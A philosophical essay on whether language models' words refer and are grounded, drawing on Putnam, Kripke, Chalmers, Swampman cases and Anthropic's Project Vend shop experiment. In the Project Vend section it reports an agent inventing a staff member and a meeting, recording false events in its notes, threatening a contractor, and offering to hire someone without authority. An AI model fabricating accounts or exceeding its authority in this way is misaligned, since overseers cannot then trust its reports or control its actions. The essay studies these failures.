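The comparison with counting words is less convincing. A medieval scribe who knew no Greek could copy a Greek text by the shapes of the letters, and the names in the copy would still refer to the people the author wrote about. So a process that responds only to the form of words can pass on their reference. A model writes new sentences instead of copying old ones, but Luke can also put "Peano" into a sentence that he has never read. (Much of the essay's evidence about training comes from ChatGPT's answers to questions about itself. The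 essay does not treat these as introspection, and ChatGPT described them as summaries of public documents.)

The designers' intentions are also too general to explain by themselves why "Peano" refers to Peano. Most of the designers have probably never thought about him. A system built to give true answers about whoever "Peano" refers to can do so only if the name already refers to somebody, and the name refers to Peano because of the people who have used it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* partly accepts this, granting that the model's outputs have meaning only because people wrote the training text intentionally. The designers' purpose may explain why the output counts as an answer and not just a string of words, but the answer's connection to Peano still comes mostly from Kripke's chain.

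### Where the positions differ

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses Marconi's distinction to sort the views in this debate by whether they allow models inferential semantics, referential semantics, both or neither. Views that allow reference also differ over where it comes from. Some say it comes from structure inside the model and others from chains of communication outside it, while the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that it comes only from the feedback that chatbots receive from people. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth. The table applies them to the example.

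| Position | Some of its defenders | "Peano was born in Italy", from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No meaning | Searle; Bender and Koller | The words follow a learned pattern |
| Inference only | Baggio and Murphy | It supports "Peano was born in Europe", but "Peano" doesn't refer |
| Reference from inside | Søgaard, in earlier work | The names refer because the model's internal map matches the world |
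| Reference from chains | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | The names refer because they did in the training text |
| Reference for chatbots only | Butlin | The names refer only if the model has learned from people's feedback |
| Reference from inside and from chains | Søgaard | The names refer, mainly through chains |

Søgaard suspects that people who say models have no meaning would, if pressed, accept that models have inferential semantics. Some of them may, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye explicitly disagree. They say that even "and" is meaningless in a model's output, because the strings it joins express nothing. Their view belongs in the table's first row. The nonsite.org essay fits best with the views that trace reference to outside causes, although it appeals to a design instead of a causal chain.

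Søgaard's case for reference from inside the model relies on the finding that models trained on different languages arrange their words in similar patterns. Researchers have matched these patterns to produce a bilingual dictionary without using any existing translations, so the arrangement must contain a good deal of information about what the words mean. But the result matches one language with another, not with the world. A model trained on Twin Earth would arrange its words as ours does, with "water" in the same place. Søgaard allows for a weaker kind of reference, to a representation of the world instead of the world itself, and thinks causal chains explain the reference of names more naturally.

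He also argues that chains alone make it too easy for a model to qualify. A model whose training goes badly might learn only that a capital letter often follows a full stop, yet it has been in contact with as much human writing as a successful model. Similarly, two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates doors with Benny. The first seems to understand the sentence better, but both have the same connection to the people who wrote the text.

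Søgaard objects to Butlin's view by imagining a model already so good at conversation that training on feedback changes nothing in it. On Butlin's view, the model would still understand language only after the training. If people downloaded copies of both versions, some copies would understand language and others would not, though no test could tell them apart. Søgaard finds this absurd. A difference only in what the copies' words referred to would be no stranger than Twin Earth, but a difference in how well they understand is much harder to believe.

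### How little understanding reference needs

Søgaard's examples are a problem for the view that a model understands a word whenever the word refers to something. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument does not depend on that view. They accept that a model might know nothing correct about a subject and still use words that refer, and their main example is a student who knows almost nothing about Peano. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* goes further and treats whether ChatGPT understands anything as irrelevant to whether its sentences are true.

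The sentence "Peano was born in Italy" might come from any of these sources:

- A photocopier reproduces it from an encyclopedia.
- Luke reads it and repeats it to a friend.
- A historian of mathematics writes it in a book.

In all three cases, "Peano" refers to Peano. The photocopier understands nothing. Luke knows where Italy is, so he can conclude that Peano was born in Europe, but he can say little else about him. The historian can explain what Peano contributed to mathematics, and might add that Italy was not yet a unified state when Peano was born. The name's link to Peano is equally good in each case, so it can't explain why the historian understands the sentence so much better than Luke does.

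A good language model can draw many of the historian's conclusions, which is evidence of inferential competence. That evidence doesn't depend on the inherited-reference argument, and the argument would apply just as well to a model that could do little more than repeat the sentence.

The debate matters to understanding in one respect. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's word "Peano" refers to nobody, and it is hard to see how the model could understand anything about Peano in particular, however well it handled the name. If Koch is right, the word refers to Peano and this obstacle is gone. But the name on the photocopy also refers to Peano, and the photocopy understands nothing, so reference alone does not show that the model understands the sentence.

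## A deployed model with live data, tools and users

Putnam's typewriter machine would keep producing sentences about apples even if every apple had vanished. Few people now use a language model that is so isolated from the world. A deployed model, meaning an AI model in use, receives outside data and affects the world through its users or tools. If apples vanished, a model with a search tool could find reports of it the same day.

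Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model writes "There are six cans of cola left." We can ask three questions about any link between the model and the cans:

- Causal contact: does a path of causes lead from the cans to the model's words?
- Sensitivity to change: would the words be different if somebody bought a can?
- A standard of correctness: does anything make the sentence a mistake if only five cans are left?

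### What each link adds

Most training on human feedback happens before release. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then adjust it using answers that people have ranked. If the raters mark down false answers, the model becomes less likely to give them. Training on text prediction alone doesn't penalize a sentence for being false, since a false sentence can be a good guess at what somebody would write. But raters working before release can't check the model's answers about later facts, such as how many cans are in the fridge today.

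A model that accepts images turns a picture into the same kind of numbers it uses for words. A photograph of the fridge puts the model in contact with the cans as they were at the time of the photograph, and a live camera would keep that contact up to date. The same goes for recorded and live sound.

When a model uses search or a live data feed, ordinary software fetches a web page or a reading and adds it to the text the model is working from. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same. The model's answer about the cola can now change as often as the shop's stock count does, although it will repeat any mistakes in the count.

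Other tools let the model change things. It writes a command in a set format, and a program carries it out and reports the result. If the model orders twelve cans and a van delivers them, its words have helped cause the delivery they describe. This is close to what Putnam called a language exit rule, which takes a speaker from words to actions. An order can also fail, even if people think the model worded it well.

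Users can act on the model's words and report back. A customer who reads that there are six cans may walk over, find the fridge empty and say so. The model can correct itself for the rest of the conversation, but the correction is usually lost afterwards unless the system saves it or developers use it in later training.

| Link | Causal contact | Sensitivity to change | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
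| Training on feedback | Through the raters | Only until training ends | What the raters reward |
| Images and sound | With whatever the sensor recorded | Only if the feed is live | None without suitable training |
| Search and live data | Through whoever or whatever supplies the data | As fast as the source changes | Agreement with the source |
| Tools that change things | In both directions | If the results come back | Success or failure of the action |
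| Users | Through what they see and report | If they report it | Their corrections, when they are right |

### The vector grounding problem

These links can make a model's words depend on the cans, but they may not make anything inside the model represent cans. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what would. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes only with such lists. It seems to go from numbers to more numbers, much as Harnad's learner, who had only a Chinese dictionary, went from symbols to more symbols. Its output may therefore be about cans only because people read it that way.

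Researchers have offered many cures for this under the name "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things they have meant by it:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, such as "rain" to rain.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's own records of sensing and moving, such as the sight of drops on a window.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "cloud" and "wet".
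- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as the medical rules that the 1970s program MYCIN consulted to diagnose blood infections.

They take referential grounding to be the basic kind because the other kinds only connect representations to other representations. A stored fact about rain or a memory of drops on a window can help only if it is already about rain. Relations between words have a further problem, because indefinitely many networks of words are consistent, and something outside the network has to explain why ours fits this world and not another.

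Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment about an implant called the sensorigraph to separate sensory richness from reference. Millions of people have the implant from birth, and it records everything they see, hear, feel and do. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word. The network would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But its only input would be recordings of other people's lives, so it would have no more direct access to footballs than a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they see this as a difference of degree.

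For referential grounding itself, they borrow two conditions from philosophers who study how brain states represent things. Roughly, an internal state *R* represents *X* only if:

1. *R* carries information about *X*, because *X* causes *R* or affects it through a longer chain.
2. *R* has survived evolution, learning or training because carrying that information helped the system to succeed.

Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire. As in Dretske's theory, a history of selection makes error possible. Natural selection kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they fire when an edge is in view, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

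In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. People write about the world, so text carries information about it, and training passes some of that information to the model. Training on feedback then favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the facts. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their best example is a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a change to one square, the network's next move was legal for the altered board. Later work found that the network relied on many local and sometimes conflicting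 rules of thumb, so its representation of the board was less unified than it first seemed.

The same method can check for mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can look at whether its internal state registers "plural", change that state to "singular", and see if the verb changes too. If it does, they have evidence that the model misrepresented the subject rather than just choosing the wrong verb.

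On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels if its training never rewarded it for representing anything else, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't give the model's internal states a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, bodily movements and the results of actions together.

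A search tool or a stock feed may still contribute something, even though the selection is mostly over before anyone connects it. Evolution shaped visual neurons long ago, yet they can detect an edge that came into existence this morning. Similarly, a model trained to answer accurately from whatever data it receives may have states whose general function is to register the facts in its data. A new stock count during deployment then gives those states a new fact about today's cans to register, and training has already set the standard for registering it correctly.

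Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that grounded states may be an important step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it. The photocopied sentence about Peano suggested the same about words. Their account adds a reason to think that something inside the model, and not just its output, could be right or wrong about the world.

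### Whose success shaped the model?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this history of selection belongs to the people who rate the model's text rather than to the model. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article appeared in 2026.) A frog whose fly detector keeps misfiring goes hungry, so the animal that represents flies also suffers from its mistakes. Raters judge a language model's text by what they know of the world, but the model receives only their verdict. Cojocariu concludes that the model gets its connection to the world from its raters.

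The causal condition is also disputed. A frog's fly detector stops firing when someone takes the fly away. Putting out a fire doesn't change a language model's weights, even though fires are among their distant causes, because people who had seen fires wrote about them. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars with a model trained on Earth. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly vacuum, and "storm" comes to mean dust. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until their own writing gets into its training data.

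The Mars story works against a model that relies only on its training, but a deployed model could do better. If the settlers connected it to their pressure gauges and weather reports, or told it where they were, its advice could change at once. The link to the gauge would also resemble the frog's link to the fly, because a different pressure would produce a different answer.

The borrowed standard is less of a defect than it sounds. Children may learn "hot" from a burn, but they learn which statements about Jupiter are true from teachers and books, and they don't get hurt by anything on Jupiter when they are wrong. We don't usually conclude that their thoughts about Jupiter belong to their teachers. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model, unlike a child, depends on people for everything it learns.

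Cojocariu would not accept a pressure gauge as a solution, though, because on this view living things achieve grounding through a series of encounters that matter to them. A cat stalking a mouse is connected to it without words, and a child knows cats before learning the word "cat". Adding a camera to a model trained on huge batches of data would give it more data but no such encounters. If grounding requires experience and concern, no list of outside links can settle whether a model has it. The disagreement is then about what happens inside the model, as it was when Harnad said understanding has to be felt.

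Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks both sides rely too much on the picture of a single hook between word and thing. We never see the hook in other people's minds, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, draw suitable conclusions, accept corrections and return to the topic later. Rhee calls this pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses a referential profile. A language model lacks the parts that come from perceiving and remembering, but it may still have a derivative profile, which training built from the traces that human practice left in language.

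Rhee accepts that a chain of speakers can keep a name connected to its bearer, and uses profiles to explain how a system uses that connection. Separating the two seems right, since Luke referred to Peano despite having almost no profile for him. The idea of a profile suits deployed models because a profile can be good in one area and poor in another, and includes accepting corrections.

### A shop run by a language model

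Anthropic's *Project Vend* is an unusually detailed record of such a system at work. In 2025 the AI company and its partner Andon Labs let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

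Claudius could search the web, change the prices on the checkout system and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It could email staff at Andon Labs, who restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

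Some of this worked. Claudius kept track of its stock and ordered more when items ran low. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also raised the price of a popular citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95, though it responded to high demand this way only once.

Other statements Claudius made had no basis. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also sold metal cubes, an office craze, at a loss because it often quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

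On 31 March the model described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. Overnight it wrote that it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it wrote that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no Sarah, Claudius threatened to find somebody else to restock the shop. When staff told it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It stopped claiming to be a person only after working out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security explained the whole thing as a joke. So Claudius used a true fact, the date, to replace one false story with another that happened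 to end the trouble. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or why it ended.

Claudius accepted a simpler correction, but only briefly. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them pointed out that they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed and said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a run with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had a browser for checking prices and a system for tracking customers and orders. Its instructions also required it to look up costs and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices and promised waiting times increased but became more realistic, and it rarely ended a week at a loss. Anthropic counts the required checks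 among the most effective changes.

Users still had to step in. Claudius and a second agent, a manager called Seymour Cash, were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January. Then an employee told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge. It withdrew the offer after being told that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

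But users can mislead an agent as easily as they can correct it. Staff were voting on a name for the manager when one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this. After further confusion, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the shop's actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to overrule it.

The manager was not much of a check either. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Sometimes the two agents wrote to each other all night about "eternal transcendence", and in one exchange they celebrated an infinite supply of future business across four continents. During those conversations they came close to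 Putnam's pair of machines, which could keep talking if the rest of the world disappeared.

### If the fridge were empty

Putnam applied his test about the vanished apples to a whole machine, but in the shop the answer can differ from one statement to the next. Anthropic didn't test this by secretly changing the facts, so the answers in the table are inferences from how Claudius got its information.

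| Subject of the statement | What the statement depended on | Would it have changed with the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an item was running low | Stock records, and people who could look in the fridge | Yes, once the records or people caught up |
| The price of a metal cube, at first | Often no research at all | Probably not |
| The price of a new product, later | Suppliers' prices | Yes, if Claudius made the required checks |
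| The account for payments | No real account | No |
| Restocking plans with Sarah | No real person | No |

If the cola had run out, Claudius would probably have stopped offering it after a short delay, as would a stockroom manager who works from a computer. But if the wholesale price of metal cubes had doubled during the first phase, Claudius might well have quoted the same price as before.

The shop's own prices are a special case because Claudius set them. When it changed the price of the citrus fruit to $2.95, what it wrote determined the price rather than reporting it. An error would show up at the checkout or later in the shop's balance.

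Passing the test doesn't guarantee a sensible response. A customer told Claudius that its $3.00 Coke Zero was being sold next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, but Claudius kept the price. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. In both cases Claudius received the relevant facts but used them badly, which is a failure of inferential competence more than of reference.

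Failing the test doesn't make a statement meaningless either. Staff could tell Claudius it was wrong about Sarah because "Andon Labs" referred to a real company whose staff list they could check. The models in both phases are well behind the best current ones, so these mistakes are a poor guide to how often agents invent things today. But they show that an agent with many working links can still say things that none of those links supports.

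### What has the link?

While Claudius was running the shop, other people were using the same model, with the same weights, for other purposes. Those weights contained nothing about the office fridge, so the link to the fridge can't belong to the weights alone. They contributed what the model had learned in training, including how to use words such as "cola" and a general skill in working from new information.

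A single session, meaning one continuous run of the model on the text it is given, is a better candidate. It can contain today's stock count and a customer's complaint. But a session is too short to have run the shop. Claudius had to keep notes because the model couldn't take in the whole history at once, so on many days it could learn last week's balance only from a file. Deleting that file would have cut the link without changing the model.

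That leaves the whole system of model, notes, checkout and messages. This system can keep its link to the fridge even when engineers replace the model, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over from 4.0. Considering the whole system also helps explain why some corrections lasted longer than others. A remark about discounts made only in conversation had little lasting effect, but the lesson that Claudius should check costs lasted much better once Anthropic had built it into the instructions and the stock system. Anthropic compares such procedures to a firm's institutional memory.

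Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has content in a system like this, and suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways. The shop supports that suggestion. The word "cola" gets its reference from a long history of human use, which reached the model through training. The stock records and the people who restock connect "the cola in our fridge" to particular cans. The conclusion that the shop should order more comes from a session in which the model has both the word and the records in its context.

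When we ask whether "the AI" understands, it also matters whether we mean the model or the whole system. Searle's robot could get wet while the man inside it stayed dry. Similarly, the shop system can be linked to the fridge even if the model alone is not. A person who relies on a diary is in a similar position, but without it they still have a body and a lifetime of memories. Without its notes, tools and users, the model has only the words it inherited from its training text.

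The cans in the fridge influenced what Claudius said through the staff who looked at them and kept it informed, just as the contents of a stockroom can influence what a manager says even if the manager never visits it. One might object that the staff did the perceiving, so the system was in touch with the cans only if the staff were part of it. But that influence exists whether we count the staff as part of the system or as outsiders.

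### More channels, more symbols?

Searle's answer to the robot reply suggests an objection to all these links. Stock counts and customer complaints reach the model as text, and photographs reach it as numbers. If symbols mean nothing to the model, it is hard to see how more of them could help.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. Our contact with the world passes through our sense organs, just as a language model's passes through what people write. In their example, a user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT gives a 99.9% chance that a marble drawn at random is red. When the user adds that the drawn marble is small, ChatGPT lowers the figure to zero. Like a person who hears about the bag over the telephone, ChatGPT has never seen it.

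A critic may object that a person, unlike the model, could go and look. Cappelen and Dever answer that someone who doubts one report can often settle the doubt with another. They add that if the critic wants the model to compare its evidence with the world without using further evidence, nobody can do that.

The objection also leaves out what the symbols depend on. A model could receive "0 cans" from a counter in the fridge or from a program that prints numbers at random. The characters are the same, but only the counter's output depends on how many cans are there. Similarly, nerve impulses are much alike whatever causes them, but we don't conclude that eyes merely give the brain more impulses.

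So the number and richness of the channels matter less than people often assume. A model trained on a million hours of recorded video might know what fridges look like and still have no contact with this one. A single line of text that somebody updates whenever a can is sold would give the model that contact.

Cappelen and Dever go much further, arguing that there is no symbol grounding problem to solve. We are surer that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it, so we accept that they can without first settling on a theory. They think we should treat ChatGPT the same way. On their view, it plainly answers questions, and anything that answers a question must have understood it. Understanding requires knowing what words mean, which requires beliefs, and they continue this chain until they conclude that ChatGPT has a complete mind. If a theory of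 grounding implies that ChatGPT can't talk about Paris, they would reject the theory. They also don't count strange mistakes as evidence against a mind, since people make them too.

The argument is weakest at its starting point. Critics such as Bender and Koller don't accept that ChatGPT answers questions in a sense that implies understanding, and they can explain why millions of users talk as if it does. Anthropic just as readily wrote that Claudius became "irked" about Sarah and "alarmed" by its confusion over who it was, but few readers would think those words settle whether it had feelings. If we can doubt those words, we can also doubt "understood", at least until we have an independent reason to accept it.

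Their reply about testimony doesn't depend on the rest of the theory. It shows that a deployed model can be in touch with particular facts even though it receives only text. Searle could accept this and still say that the model understands none of the text. But he would say the same if the model could see the fridge perfectly, so his reason can't be that the model lacks a link to the world.

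## The same mind in different surroundings

Engineers replaced the model that ran Anthropic's office shop and left the links to the fridge in place. The opposite experiment keeps the same mind and changes its surroundings, which can separate the effects of past links from those of present ones. Sim Oscar has been linked to simulated rain since childhood and still is, so we can't tell from his case whether past or present links give his word "rain" its content.

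### Two newcomers to a simulation

Chalmers separates them with a pair of cases in his essay on *The Matrix*. In the first, someone has lived an ordinary life until yesterday, when a scientist secretly connected them to a simulation. They seem to fly to Las Vegas and gamble in a casino, but they are in a laboratory in Tucson. In the second, the person and the simulation both began recently, and the person has a full set of apparent memories. This is a computer version of Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun recently, with fossils already in the ground.

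Suppose that both people seem to be in a casino and to remember a childhood in Sydney. Chalmers's verdicts are opposite:

| Belief | Connected yesterday | Created yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| "I am in a casino" | False | True |
| "I was born in Sydney" | True | False |

The two people could be exactly alike inside and receive the same signals. Chalmers explains the difference by saying that a person's idea of the outside world is anchored to the reality where they have spent most of their life. The first person learned the word "casino" from people who had dealt with real casinos, and one day in a simulation does not undo that. Their thought is still about real casinos, and it is false because they aren't in one. Chalmers says much the same about someone who is dreaming now but has usually been awake.

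The second person had no life before the simulation, so only the simulation determines what their words refer to. Their word "casino" refers to virtual casinos, and they are in one. But they never had the childhood they seem to remember.

The verdict on the first person fits the externalist view that a quick trip to Twin Earth would not make Oscar start thinking about XYZ. The verdict on the second is easier to dispute. A day-old link may not be enough, even without a competing anchor, and someone who thinks content comes only from past contact would say that this person is not yet thinking about anything.

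### Swampman

Davidson defended a verdict of that kind in his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind". He imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

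Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and can't remember his house. Internalists can accept this, since remembering requires a past just as knowing requires truth. But Davidson also held that Swampman doesn't mean "house" by the sound "house", because it never learned the word. He could not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

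Ruth Millikan had reached a similar conclusion in 1984 for a different reason. On her theory, a state represents something because of its function, and its function depends on what earlier states of the same kind did that helped them get copied. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors survive and pass on hearts. An accidental double of you would have no ancestors, so its states would have no functions. Millikan allowed that it might be conscious exactly as you are, but said it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears.

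Dretske, whose theory also relies on functions, illustrated the point with a car. Suppose a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of your car, and a pointer on its dashboard doesn't move as the tank empties. In your car, that would be a broken fuel gauge, but nobody put the duplicate's pointer there to show the fuel level, so it isn't failing at anything. Dretske went further than Millikan and accepted that Swampman would have no conscious experiences either.

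These theories also differ over how long Swampman would have to wait before its states were about anything. If learning can give states their functions, Swampman might have a state about rain once it had learned to carry an umbrella after getting soaked a few times. Davidson thinks it would first need a history of dealing with things and with other speakers. If the learning mechanisms must themselves have evolved, Swampman might never have states about anything.

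### Can a theory do without the past?

Fodor's proposal that foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do doesn't depend on the thinker's history, since it concerns how the thinker would respond now to dogs or foxes. Swampman's brain would respond to them just as Davidson's did, so Fodor could say that Swampman thinks about dogs from the start. Theories based on internal organization give a similar result for narrow content, since Swampman draws every conclusion that Davidson would have drawn.

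The simplest argument on this side is that we would need to credit Swampman with thoughts to predict what it does. It looks out at the rain, says "I'd better take an umbrella" and takes one. Those who think that having thoughts depends on having the right history can compare Swampman to a perfect forged banknote, which buys the same things as a real one but is not money, because it came from the wrong place. The comparison is not very close, though, because a forged note works only if people mistake it for a genuine one, while Swampman's umbrella keeps the rain off regardless of what people believe about Swampman.

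David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson also object that if we discovered our species had no evolutionary past, we would be astonished, but we would hardly conclude that we had no beliefs. David Papineau defends the theory by saying that it describes what beliefs actually are, as chemists describe what water is. An imaginary duplicate does not refute the theory, just as an imaginary liquid that looks like water does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. This answers the Swampman objection, but it also gives up some of the support that imaginary cases seemed to provide for the view that beliefs depend on history.

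Theories that base content only on present links imply that Oscar, on his quick trip, would be right to call XYZ "water" as soon as he landed. Nearly all externalists deny this.

A mixed theory would fit both of Chalmers's verdicts if a word's reference depended on past contact where there has been some, and on present surroundings where there has been none. A critic could still object that present surroundings aren't enough to give Swampman's words reference, because Swampman seems to itself to be using words as it always has, but it has no earlier use to continue.

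### A copied brain that gets a camera

Swampman matches Davidson by luck, but a deliberate copy has a causal link to the original. Suppose technicians scan Oscar's brain and run an emulation of it. The emulation would have been different if Oscar had never learned the word "rain", so his contact with rain helped shape it. Millikan holds that functions normally pass from one thing to the next by copying. A theory based on history can therefore let the emulation inherit Oscar's content, although someone who thinks each thinker must do its own learning would object.

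Sim Oscar has the same causal topology as Oscar, so technicians who saved both brains could end up with two identical files. A third copy could arise by chance. If engineers ran all three, each with a camera on a roof, and it started to rain, all three would say "It is raining." The table shows what "rain" would refer to for each of them at that moment.

| Source of the file | If past links decide | If present links decide | Mixed theory |
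|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | Rain | Rain | Rain |
| Sim Oscar | Simulated rain | Rain | Simulated rain |
| Chance | Nothing yet | Rain | Rain |

According to theories in which past links matter, the same camera makes the first emulation right and the second wrong. An internalist would add that all three share whatever narrow content the word has.

If somebody lost the labels, no examination of the files could show which was which. Similarly, identical twins can sit for identical photographs, but each photograph is of the twin who sat for it. The harder question is whether such a difference could amount to a difference in understanding. All three emulations could warn us to bring in the washing, and the second one's mistake would cause no trouble. The mistake might not last, because the second emulation would now have a growing history with real rain.

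### Slow switching

Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep and he never finds out. The next morning he calls the liquid from the tap "water", and he is wrong. Over the next twenty years, he drinks XYZ every day and talks about it with people whose word "water" refers to it. It would then be strange to insist that he is still wrong whenever he calls it "water". Most externalists think his word comes to refer to XYZ at some point, though nobody can say exactly when. Philosophers call this slow switching.

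Words sometimes change their reference without anyone deciding that they should. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used the name for the island, and others followed him. Peter Ludlow argued that something similar often happens to individual speakers' words when they move between communities. An American child who moves to England may keep talking about "robins" without noticing that the local bird is a different species.

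Slow switching also affects the person who was connected to a simulation yesterday. If they stay there for decades, their word "casino" should gradually come to cover the virtual casinos they visit. Chalmers's cases of recent and lifelong connection would then be two ends of a range, with no sharp boundary between them.

It isn't clear what happens to the old meaning. If the new one simply replaces it, Oscar's vivid memory of swimming in water as a boy becomes a false belief about swimming in XYZ. If he keeps both, he can confuse them without having any way to notice. Boghossian gave an example in which a man called Peter once saw the tenor Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Long after an unnoticed move to Twin Earth, Peter hears Pavarotti's twin sing, and reasons as follows:

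1. Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
2. The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
3. So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

If the memory is still about the Pavarotti of Earth, the name refers to different men in the two premises and the argument is invalid. A duplicate of Peter who had stayed on Earth could go through the same steps and reason validly. So even inferential competence, which looked purely internal, may depend on the surroundings if it requires valid reasoning. An externalist could answer that Peter's skill is intact and that he has merely assumed, falsely, that there is only one Pavarotti. That seems a fair description, since more training in logic would not help him.

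### Would the thinker know?

Descartes thought he could know what he was thinking while suspending judgment about everything around him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains that externalism seems to threaten this. Descartes might have to find out which trees his thought was connected to before he could know that it was about elms and not beeches. Slow switching makes the worry more pressing, because Oscar has had both kinds of thought.

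Burge argued in 1988 that Oscar would still know what he was thinking. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", that thought contains the thought that water is wet, so "water" means the same in both. The same is true of "tree" when a vat brain describes its own thoughts. Burge also denied that Oscar must be able to tell his thought apart from its twin to know what he is thinking.

Boghossian replied in 1989 that such a judgment could be true without being knowledge. Suppose that somebody finally tells Oscar about the switching but not about the dates. If we ask whether he was thinking about H₂O or XYZ on a certain day last year, he can't say. Boghossian's argument runs roughly like this:

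1. If Oscar knew last year what he was thinking, and has forgotten nothing, he knows it now.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't know it now.
4. So he didn't know last year.

The first premise is doubtful, because people can lose knowledge by learning something new. Suppose you know that there is a barn in a field. If a friend then tells you that the area is full of painted barn fronts, you may no longer know that there is a barn there, even though you have forgotten nothing. Burge later disputed the third line, arguing that memory can preserve a thought's original content, so Oscar can still think last year's thought and know that he had it, even if he can't say which planet he was on.

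Burge's argument is convincing for thoughts a person is currently having, but it gives Oscar very little self-knowledge. He can know that he is thinking that water is wet, in whatever sense he now gives "water", without being able to tell that sense from the twin sense. The argument also doesn't directly cover beliefs he holds but isn't currently thinking about.

If Oscar does know his own thoughts by reflection, he might be able to deduce facts about his surroundings from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It would be surprising if he could work out by reflection alone that he was not on the other planet. Knowing what one is thinking seems to be separate from knowing where one is, and any externalist account has to explain why.

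### A payment that may not be real

Developers can put an AI agent in a situation like this whenever they test it. Suppose two copies of an agent each have a tool for paying suppliers. One copy's tool is connected to a bank, while the other has a mock tool that returns the same messages but moves no money. Each copy calls its tool to pay Hill Farm £40, receives the message "Payment accepted", and writes "I have paid Hill Farm £40."

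The model learned "paid" from text by people who used the word for real payments. If a language model's words can inherit reference from such text, both agents are talking about real money, even the one whose tool makes only mock payments. That agent is then like the person who was connected to a simulation yesterday, and its sentence is false. It is unlike someone who has spent their whole life in a simulation, whose word "rain" refers to simulated rain.

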